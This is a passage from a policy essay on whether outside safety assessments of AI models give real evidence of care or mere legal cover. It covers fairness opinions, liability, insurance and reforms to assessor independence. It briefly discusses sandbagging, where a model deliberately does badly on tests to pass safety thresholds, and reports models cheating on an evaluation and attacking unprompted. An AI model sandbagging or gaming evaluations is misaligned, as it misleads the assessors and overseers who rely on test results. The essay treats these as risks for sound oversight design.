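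**Did the report come in time?** Bankers normally deliver their letter just before the board votes, though they may have raised doubts earlier. AI assessors rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days, while certification in aviation takes months. Developers sometimes update a model during the assessment, which makes the earlier results out of date. One better example is gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. Before releasing it, OpenAI sent outside reviewers early drafts of its risk assessment and asked for criticism, so they could question the company's reasoning before it was final.

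An assessment is more likely to be cover if nobody acts on its findings. Bankers' objections sometimes lead to a better price, but nobody has counted how often. The evidence for AI is also thin, but some of it is public. According to Brundage and colleagues, British and American government testers found safety problems that developers addressed before release. Those assessments were not pure cover, because the findings changed the product. But these changes do not show that a developer would cancel a release, which costs far more than repairing a filter.

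### Does the comparison with fairness opinions hold?

AI assessors depend on repeat business much as banks do, and even a nonprofit that charges nothing needs developers to invite it back. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may avoid findings that could cost them access to future models. A developer that gets bad publicity from one report may also share less next time.

Commercial AI assessors may depend on each client even more than a large bank does. Other professions often treat a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees as a threat to the auditor's independence. An AI assessor could easily exceed that limit because there are so few frontier developers. If it had only five clients and each paid the same amount, each would provide 20 percent of its fees.

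Both kinds of assessor also rely on information from the client. At the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, the auditor would not detect a system that the company had kept secret. AI assessors may not even know which version of a model they are testing, whereas a banker given poor forecasts still knows which company they describe. Some AI companies switch to a weaker version when their servers are overloaded, without telling testers.

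These similarities explain why a developer might get a favorable report too easily, but AI assessors also publish findings that a bank would probably keep private. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the main measurement failed, and the UK AI Security Institute reported GPT-6 Astra's unprompted attacks. Both assessors were willing to embarrass a company whose cooperation they needed. These few examples show that at least some assessors are free to criticize, though they don't show how many findings stayed private.

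Some assessors also refuse payment, as Transluce does for its OpenAI pilot. This removes the incentive that critics of fairness opinions complain about most, although the assessor still needs access from the company. Someone else must then pay for the assessment. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an assessment at the lowest assurance level could cost about $300,000 to $600,000. Few nonprofits could afford many of those without donors, who can also have preferences.

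Methods for evaluating AI are less mature than methods for valuing companies, so a favorable AI report is weaker evidence. Bankers can disagree about a discount rate, but they use familiar methods and can often compare their answer with a market price, while AI evaluators have neither. A model may also have seen the test questions during training, and companies often decline to promise that they won't train on an assessor's tests. But if an assessor gets a model to produce working instructions for a cyberattack, the developer can't dismiss the result as a difference of professional opinion, as it could with a banker's valuation.

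A more unusual difficulty is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, for example to stay below a safety threshold. A company's managers can mislead their banker with false forecasts, but an AI assessor may also have to worry about being misled by the model.

Sandbagging could remove much of the benefit of a stricter assessor. Suppose half of the 100 unsafe models in the example always behave well enough to pass. The stricter assessor passes those 50 and 15 of the other 50. The risk after a pass is then 65 / (891 + 65), or 6.8 percent, about the same as when developers could try three assessors. Hiring more assessors would not help much, because these models would fool them too. Requiring two independent passes would lower the risk only to 5.8 percent, compared with about 1 percent if no model gamed the tests. Nobody knows how many dangerous models would do this, so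 one half is only an illustration.

The last difference is who gets hurt and whether a court can repair the harm. If a careless board sells a company too cheaply, a court can order someone to pay the shareholders the difference, as one did when it made RBC pay for its part in the Rural/Metro sale. Shareholders usually also get to vote on the deal. An AI model may cause deaths, which no court can reverse, and the people it harms may never have used it or heard of the assessor.

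The comparison with fairness opinions fits best when a developer pays an assessor for a narrow test and controls what it publishes, and less well when an unpaid assessor chooses its own questions and can publish the answers. But poor measurement and sandbagging can make even an honest, independent report misleading, and better incentives alone would not solve that.

### Can courts tell cover from care?

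A court that asked all five questions would give little weight to cover, but research on employment law suggests that courts may apply less scrutiny. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found that employers' grievance procedures, evaluation systems and anti-harassment policies came to symbolize compliance with discrimination law, first inside companies and later in court. They call this legal endogeneity, meaning that companies help shape the standard by which judges later assess them.

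The researchers examined a random sample of 1,024 federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred from the mere existence of such procedures that an employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to do so when the plaintiffs had little power and when the case turned on something about the employer that outsiders could not observe.

Both conditions could arise in a lawsuit over AI. An injured person may have far less money than the developer, and outsiders cannot see most of the developer's testing. A judge who cannot easily assess that testing may be tempted to treat the existence of an audit as proof that the developer took care.

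In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Krawiec made a related argument about ethics codes, training and other internal programs. Many US laws reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance program. But companies can easily imitate the signs of an effective program, and courts have trouble judging whether a program was effective after something has gone wrong. The federal sentencing guidelines that Krawiec examined stated that failing to prevent an offense does not by itself make a program ineffective. That is sensible, since even a good program will miss some misconduct, but it leaves courts to judge the program largely by its design and paperwork.

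She expected some companies to keep profiting from illegal conduct behind a convincing program. She also expected honest companies to have to buy expensive programs, because a court might punish them more harshly without one. If AI audits had the same effect, a careful developer might spend money on a fashionable audit instead of better safeguards.

Writers on AI use "audit-washing" or "safety-washing" for similar behavior, in which a weak audit makes a company or product look safer than it is. In *Algorithmic Auditing*, Goodman and Trehu (2023) note that audits can be a condition for immunity from liability. A weak audit is then especially valuable to a company because it brings legal protection as well as good publicity. But they also say that audits uniquely improve our understanding of how algorithms affect people.

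Not everyone accepts the more pessimistic view. The legal scholars Arlen and Kraakman, whom Krawiec cites as opponents, supported lighter penalties for companies with compliance programs. If a company gets no credit for looking for misconduct, it has less reason to look. Krawiec herself accepts that the programs are not inherently bad and that most managers probably want to prevent violations. Later scholars, replying to Edelman's work, argue that corporate procedures sometimes advance equality, though not usually.

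Edelman and colleagues also measured what judges inferred, not whether discrimination occurred, and a judge who trusts a grievance procedure may be right if the procedure works. Internal policies are easier to imitate than a report by an outsider with its own reputation, so the findings may apply more to a developer's own testing than to an independent assessment. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*. They argue that internal audits easily become safety-washing, and that external audits are better but need credible standards, which they don't think the industry can credibly write itself.

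*Outsider Oversight*, by Raji, Xu and colleagues, argues that AI policy has neglected what other fields have learned about how outsiders can take part effectively in audits. *Catastrophic Liability*, by Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), cites earlier research for two contrasting examples of compliance in the nuclear industry. Before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan's system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts, so serious dangers persisted despite formal compliance. But judges, lawyers and insurers told other researchers that thorough records of how an operator manages risk can significantly reduce its liability. Paperwork can therefore be evidence of care, provided that someone checks whether it describes what the company does.

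### Would the reliance defense protect an AI company's directors?

Suppose a Delaware company builds a model that writes software. It hires an assessor to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the assessor finds that it could not. The board approves the release the next day. A month later, criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients die. The company pays large settlements, and its shareholders sue the directors to recover the money for the company.

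No court appears to have applied section 141(e), the statute behind the reliance defense, to an AI assessment. If courts treated the assessor like any other expert, the report would protect directors who relied in good faith on its findings about biological weapons risk, as long as the company had chosen the assessor carefully. It would not protect them on hacking, because the assessor never examined it.

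If the company's head of security had told the directors that the model performed poorly at hacking, and they had no reason to doubt it, they could rely on that instead of the narrow outside report. A court would therefore look at everything the board received, and the outside report might be a small part of it.

The directors would probably owe nothing even without the reliance defense, because the shareholders would have to prove gross negligence or, if the company had the usual charter clause, disloyalty or bad faith. The board could also point out that it had consulted an expert. Bebchuk and Kahan cite a federal appeals court that treated a board's consultation with a bank as one sign that the directors had not abused their discretion.

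The directors' position would be much worse if they had learned from an internal memo that the model had broken into test networks, because a report on biology would not excuse them for ignoring the memo. They would also struggle to show good faith if they had kept the assessment narrow to avoid a bad result on hacking. A director with a background in computer security might have less protection than the others, as the investment banker on Emerging Communications' board did.

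The wording of an assessor's report also affects how much cover it gives directors. If the first page warns that nobody outside the company has tested the model for hacking, directors can't plausibly say they thought someone had. A vague statement that the model is "acceptably safe" might give them a better excuse. An honest account of an assessment's limits can therefore be less useful to a board that only wants protection, even though it is more useful to the public.

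### What would the company owe the victims?

The patients' families would more likely sue the company than its directors, and section 141(e) would not help the company. If the families argued ordinary negligence, a jury might have to decide whether the company took reasonable care.

The appeals court that counted consulting a bank in the directors' favor was judging how they made their decision, but in another case that Bebchuk and Kahan describe, a New York court relied on a fairness opinion to conclude that the price itself was not shockingly low. The hospital case raises questions about both how the directors decided and what the company did. The directors could benefit from having consulted someone, but the families would ask whether the company took reasonable precautions against hacking, and a report on biological weapons contains almost no evidence about that.

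The company may not be able to defend narrow testing by showing that its competitors also test narrowly. US courts consider industry custom, but they don't have to accept it as reasonable. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault because the tug had no working radio receiver, even though many other tugs didn't have one either. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo that could be lost without it.

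A similar comparison could count against the AI company. Suppose a proper test for hacking would have cost $600,000, the top of the range that Brundage and colleagues give for a basic assessment, and the attack caused $1 billion in damage. The test would have been worth buying if it had more than a 0.06 percent chance of preventing the attack ($600,000 / $1 billion). This assumes the company would have acted on a bad result. If it would have released the model anyway, the test would have prevented nothing, but the company would look more careless.

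The narrow report could even help the families. It would show that the company knew how to hire an outside assessor and had done so for one serious danger but not another. The company might answer that biological weapons were the greater threat and that it could not test for everything. A jury could reasonably accept this answer if the company had compared the risks at the time, but it should be more skeptical if the company did so only after the attack.

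The company would also argue that the criminals were responsible. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that other people cause if the operator's security was inadequate, and they argue that AI companies should bear similar responsibility. Courts have not settled how far a developer is liable for other people's misuse of its model.

The directors and the company can therefore have different reasons to want an assessment. In the hospital case, the directors would probably pay nothing while the company paid heavily. A cheap, narrow report might be enough for a director worried mainly about a shareholder lawsuit, but a company worried about paying victims would want an assessor to find the danger before the release. Directors who own shares or care about the company's survival would want that too, so the conflict is only partial.

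A large enough disaster could leave the company unable to pay. If a company worth $50 billion caused $500 billion in damage, its victims could recover only about a tenth of their losses unless insurance or someone else covered the rest. The company would also have less financial reason to prevent damage it could never pay for. For nuclear power, the US Congress responded to this problem by capping liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. This helps victims get money quickly, but as Kierans and colleagues note, the cap does not limit the harm itself.

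They nevertheless think that a liability cap could encourage AI developers to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily, with a federal body certifying compliance. Whether this would be a good bargain depends on how often the certifier would refuse to certify. If it were as lenient as the first assessor in the example, 98 percent of models would qualify for the cap, including 90 of the 100 unsafe ones.

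## What would make an outside assessment evidence of care?

An outside assessment is good evidence of care when the assessor is free to object and the developer has to respond. Most reform proposals focus on the assessor, changing who chooses it, who pays it, or what it loses by approving a dangerous model. These changes achieve little if the developer's board can ignore the report, so the board also needs a duty to respond to it.

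### Why a flat fee isn't enough

Even if the rules ban fees that depend on the findings, as the text of California's SB 813 does for IVOs, an assessor on a flat fee wants more work from the same client. Suppose it earns $500,000 for each yearly assessment, whatever it finds. If r is the chance that the developer renews the contract each year, the assessor can expect r / (1 − r) further assessments. With a 90 percent chance of renewal, that is nine more, worth $4.5 million. If one harsh report permanently cuts the chance to 50 percent, the assessor can expect only one more, worth $500,000.

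The harsh report therefore costs the assessor $4 million, although no fee depended on a result. Removing that loss requires someone other than the developer to decide who gets the next contract.

### Assignment and payment by a neutral body

A public body could collect a levy from developers and use it to hire an assessor for each of them. Developers could then not reward a lenient assessor with more work. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small enough to depend financially on the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay assessors.

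This proposal has the best evidence. In the Gujarat experiment, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, although that reform also raised fees and added re-checks.

The main difficulty is that few organizations can test a frontier model, whereas many laboratories can sample wastewater. If only two of five approved assessors knew how to test whether a model could help with biological weapons, a random draw would pick an unqualified one 60 percent of the time. Drawing only from the qualified two would solve that problem, but the public body would then find it hard to drop either for poor work. The developer would also still control access, so the law would have to give the assessor a right to see what it needs.

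Donations are easier to arrange than a levy, but donors have interests too. Miles Brundage now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that AVERI's funders include Fathom, which hoped to certify models in California, and the AI Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. Both could gain business if audits became common.

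### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

An assessor that wrongly approves a model mostly risks its reputation. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a developer must pay the claims. The insurer could inspect the developer or hire an assessor to do so, and that assessor would then work for a client that wants to know about any problems.

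Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout 2025) describes how the American pool of nuclear insurers employs engineers, inspects plants and adds surcharges for poor results. A 1981 study calculated from the premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of reactor operation. The government's 1975 estimate was once in 20,000. With 100 reactors running, the insurers' rate would mean an accident every four years, and the government's one every 200 years. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate.

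The insurers may have benefited from hindsight, because the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, between the government's estimate and the study of premiums. Trout also works for the AI Underwriting Company, though it did not fund his research.

Insurance against hacking is a much less encouraging precedent. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) says that insurers relied on questionnaires and set most premiums by a customer's revenue or industry. A company that improved its security often paid no less. Many insurers avoided closer inspections because they feared losing customers to competitors. They had their own money at stake, but they still had the same reason to please clients as an auditor who wants repeat business.

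Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to help clients limit their legal liability without making the clients' systems much safer. A reply on the Institute for Law & AI's website argues that insurers who have sold a policy gain from every loss they prevent, citing car insurers that offer safety training and monitor driving. But car insurers can learn from a huge number of crashes, which is also why Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may do well with self-driving cars.

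Nuclear insurers had few accidents to learn from, so data alone does not explain their success. They also had a monopoly on some compulsory coverage, so a plant operator that disliked their inspections could not switch insurers for that coverage. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout argued that insurers who pool their money have more reason to fund safety research, because no competitor can copy the results and undercut them. This suggests that compulsory AI insurance would work better with one specialized insurer than with many competing ones.

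### Can insurers price a disaster that has never happened?

Insurers can price a danger without a record of losses by studying how an accident might happen. Trout finds that they have done this fairly well for dangers they knew about, such as nuclear accidents. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped with COVID-19.

Insurers have done badly with dangers they had not considered. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterward, the price of each dollar of coverage at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. An AI insurer can't price a kind of accident that nobody has thought of, though it could at least try to price a cyberattack.

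Dean Ball, who proposed a liability shield for certified developers, doubts that insurers can model AI risks at all. In a discussion on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, a reader answered that certifiers would have the same problem. If nobody can estimate the risk, an assessor has little basis for calling it acceptable. An insurer at least has to set a premium, and it loses money if the premium is too low.

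Losses with no upper limit are less of an obstacle to pricing than they seem, because every policy has a limit. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $2 billion and puts the yearly chance of a disaster at least that large at 1 percent. Its expected payout for such disasters is

0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million a year,

whether the damage would be $2 billion or $500 billion.

For the same reason, the insurer would gain nothing from a precaution that shrank a $500 billion disaster to $50 billion, since it would pay $2 billion either way. A developer that would go bankrupt in both cases has no financial reason to take the precaution either. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* makes this argument about uninsurable risks and turns to punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Insurance can therefore encourage a developer to make disasters less likely, but it does much less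 to limit the size of the worst ones.

Few insurers want to sell even the capped policy. Based on his conversations with insurers, Trout thinks some might offer a few hundred million dollars of coverage for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. At 10 percent, ten years of premiums would cover one full loss, before costs and profit. He expects the market to fail if the law requires much more than $500 million of coverage.

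Insurers are also withdrawing AI coverage from ordinary businesses. State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of their requests to exclude AI from corporate policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the think tank CSIS. CSIS says the biggest obstacle is that insurers can't see how customers use AI or whether their safeguards exist. A good outside assessment would supply some of that information, so insurers may need better assessments before they can replace the existing ones. Fathom sponsored the research.

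Trout would require a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of coverage for named catastrophes. He would not let them use captives, subsidiaries that insure their own parent company, because then no outsider's money would be at risk. If the market could not supply the coverage, the developers could form a mutual, an insurer they own together. Each would have a reason to watch the others, since they would share the losses. But they would also control the insurer that inspects them, and might all prefer lenient inspections.

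Investors could provide some of the money instead. Under a catastrophe bond, they put up collateral and lose it if a defined disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests regulators could require developers to have such bonds to get a license. Someone would still have to define the disaster clearly enough that a court could tell whether it had happened.

Insurance also works only if victims can sue. If a safe harbor removes their claims, premiums stop reflecting the danger, as the Institute for Law & AI argued in response to a draft policy report. A state that wanted insurers to discipline AI developers would therefore undermine its own policy by adopting the liability shield that California considered in 2025.

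### Licensed verifiers that compete for developers

Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* starts from a different problem, that governments know less about AI than developers do and write rules too slowly. Under their plan, a government sets the safety results it wants and licenses private regulators, and each developer must buy oversight from one of them. For example, the government might set a maximum rate at which a model gives usable help with weapons and leave each private regulator to work out how to measure it. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the developers buying oversight.

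Competition could produce better and cheaper tests, but the Institute for Law & AI objects that it could also produce more lenient ones if developers choose and pay their verifiers. A government can prevent this only if it can tell when a verifier is missing the target, which is hard when the target concerns rare disasters. Suppose the government allows a 1 percent yearly chance of a major disaster, and a lenient verifier lets the chance rise to 5 percent. The chance of five years without a disaster is still 77 percent (0.95⁵), so the government could learn very little from a clean record.

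Ball's answer is to make losing a license a severe penalty. In his voluntary version, if a state revoked a verifier's license, every developer that verifier had certified would also lose its legal protection. Developers would then have a reason to avoid careless verifiers. But if one verifier had certified most of the large developers, the state would hesitate to punish it, because careful developers would lose their protection too. Ball accepts that revoking a license would have serious consequences and that a state would do it only after quite serious harm.

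There is little direct evidence yet. Connecticut may license up to five IVOs in a pilot that starts in July 2027, and the University of Connecticut will evaluate it. In July 2026, members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would make the largest developers hire licensed IVOs. OpenAI's proposal would have developers retain an auditor without such a license, which Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticizes as a weakness.

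### A supervisor for the auditors

After the Enron accounting scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. The board registers firms that audit public companies, sets auditing standards, inspects samples of the firms' work, and can fine or ban firms. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the auditors know that the board may later inspect their work.

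An AI supervisor could do the same for evaluators. It would address a gap that CSIS sees in Illinois and New York, which require outside audits of frontier developers but do not license the auditors. Brundage and colleagues also list credible oversight of auditors among the conditions for their plan. There is tentative evidence from Gujarat that re-checks can improve even client-paid audits, so supervision may help without a new payment system.

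Accounting inspectors can compare an audit with detailed standards, but AI has few such standards. Without them, an inspector may end up checking only that the paperwork is complete, and auditors would learn to produce complete paperwork. The supervisor would also need to recruit from the small group of people who can do the assessments.

Inspectors could begin with checks that need less judgment. They could rerun a sample of tests and compare the raw results with the published report. They could also confirm that the assessor tested the model version it named and disclosed everything the developer had refused to show it.

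### Should careless assessors have to pay?

NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, asks in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) whether auditors should be liable for faulty audits "as public fiduciaries," and not just to the clients who hire them. If victims could sue, an assessor would have a reason to consider people outside the company, whose interests no contract protects.

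The finance and mining cases offer limited support. RBC had to pay damages over the Rural/Metro sale, but for misleading its client, not for carelessness. The Munich court has not yet decided whether TÜV SÜD must pay the Brumadinho victims.

Because strict liability applies even to careful assessors, it could drive good ones away. Suppose an assessor charges $600,000 for an assessment that carries a 0.1 percent chance of a $1 billion claim. The expected cost of the claim is $1 million, more than the fee. A responsible assessor might refuse the work, while one with few assets might accept it because it couldn't pay the claim anyway.

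The Future Society, a nonprofit, told NTIA that absolute liability would "erroneously presuppose" that auditors can detect novel risks. A working paper summarized by Oxford Law Blogs (2026) also rejects strict liability for firms that check compliance with AI rules and prefers requirements for transparency and good governance.

Capped liability for negligence would be easier to bear. A cap of ten times the fee would put $6 million at risk in this example, and only if the assessor had been careless. Even so, assessors might respond as banks did and fill their reports with exclusions. Legislators who adopt such a rule should therefore also set a minimum scope for the assessment.

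### What should developers disclose?

Disclosure is the easiest reform to start with. A developer could publish:

- the assessor's fee and any other business between them
- the question it asked and the version of the model it supplied
- the information it refused to provide
- every assessor it approached about the model, including any that declined or did not finish.

The last item would expose opinion shopping. Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial ties and standard contract terms that would make such shopping harder.

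However, disclosure doesn't remove the incentives. Twitter's banks disclosed their contingent fees but still collected them only if the deal closed. People harmed by a model may never have seen the assessment report, although a court could read it later.

A developer could also evade the last requirement by sounding out assessors over the phone before it signs a contract. To make this harder, the assessor and developer could register the question with an independent body before serious discussions begin, so that outsiders could ask why if no report followed.

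### What must the board do?

Developers have fixed problems that government testers found without a regulation requiring them to, so *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* goes too far in arguing that evaluations depend entirely on regulations that demand action after a worrying result. Still, an honest report may change nothing if nobody has to act on it. A board that wants its decision to depend on the evidence can impose three duties on itself.

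Before an outside assessment begins, the directors should decide what they need to know and which result would stop the release. If they set the limit at one successful attack in 1,000, managers can't decide after seeing the results that four in 1,000 is good enough. The assessor should remain free to add questions, since the developer may have missed a danger. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's.

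The board should also receive the report while it can still say no to the launch. A delay becomes much more expensive once the company has announced a launch date and signed up customers. The schedule should leave time for repairs and a second test, and the board should revisit its decision after any later change to the model.

Finally, managers should answer each adverse finding in writing. They can repair the problem, dispute the finding with evidence, or explain why the company accepts the risk. The answer should name the person responsible and a date for any remaining work.

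Lawyers may resist this because a plaintiff could obtain the answers. Schwarcz and Wolff describe lawyers in cyber investigations who did not want a record of which safeguards had been in place. The worry is reasonable, since a weak excuse looks bad in court. But the adverse report would be in the company's files anyway, and leaving it unanswered may look worse than a weak answer.

### Two board files for one release

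Suppose a company wants to release a software-writing model on June 1. Its main concern is that criminals will get past the safeguards and use the model to break into computer networks. In both versions of the board file, an outside assessor has written a report and the minutes record that the directors discussed it.

| | The file that suggests cover | The file that suggests care |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Review the safeguards," with no limit for failure | On March 2, the board asks how often attacks succeed and sets a limit of one in 1,000 |
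| Choice of assessor | Managers approached three firms but name only one | Managers name all three and explain their choice |
| Access | Five days with the model | Six weeks with the model, its filters and the company's earlier test records |
| First result | No successes in 200 attacks | 21 successes in 5,000 attacks |
| Date of the report | May 31 | April 27 |
| Response | "The board noted the report." | Engineers repair the filters, and the assessor tries 5,000 new attacks, of which one succeeds |
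| Decision | Release on June 1 | Release on June 22 |

The first report in the cover file looks better because none of its 200 attacks succeeded, but that result can't confidently rule out an attack success rate of 1.5 percent, which is 15 times the limit the careful board set. At that rate, 200 independent attempts would all fail about 5 percent of the time (0.985²⁰⁰).

The second test in the care file is much more informative. If the true rate were still one in 1,000, the assessor would expect five successes in 5,000 attempts, and would see one or none only about 4 percent of the time. These calculations apply only to attacks like the ones the assessor tried, so a criminal with a new method might succeed more often.

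The careful board also accepts one problem the company has not fixed. The assessor reports that it could not examine how employees use the model internally. The head of security answers that this release concerns outside customers, and the board orders a separate review by September 1. The directors gave a reason and a deadline that others can judge, though a critic could call that too slow.

A plaintiff could point to the 21 successful attacks as proof that the company knew its safeguards were weak. The company could answer that it repaired them, paid for another test and gave up three weeks of sales. The delay is good evidence that the report changed the decision. The assessor should keep its own dated copy of the March question to show that nobody wrote it after the results came in.
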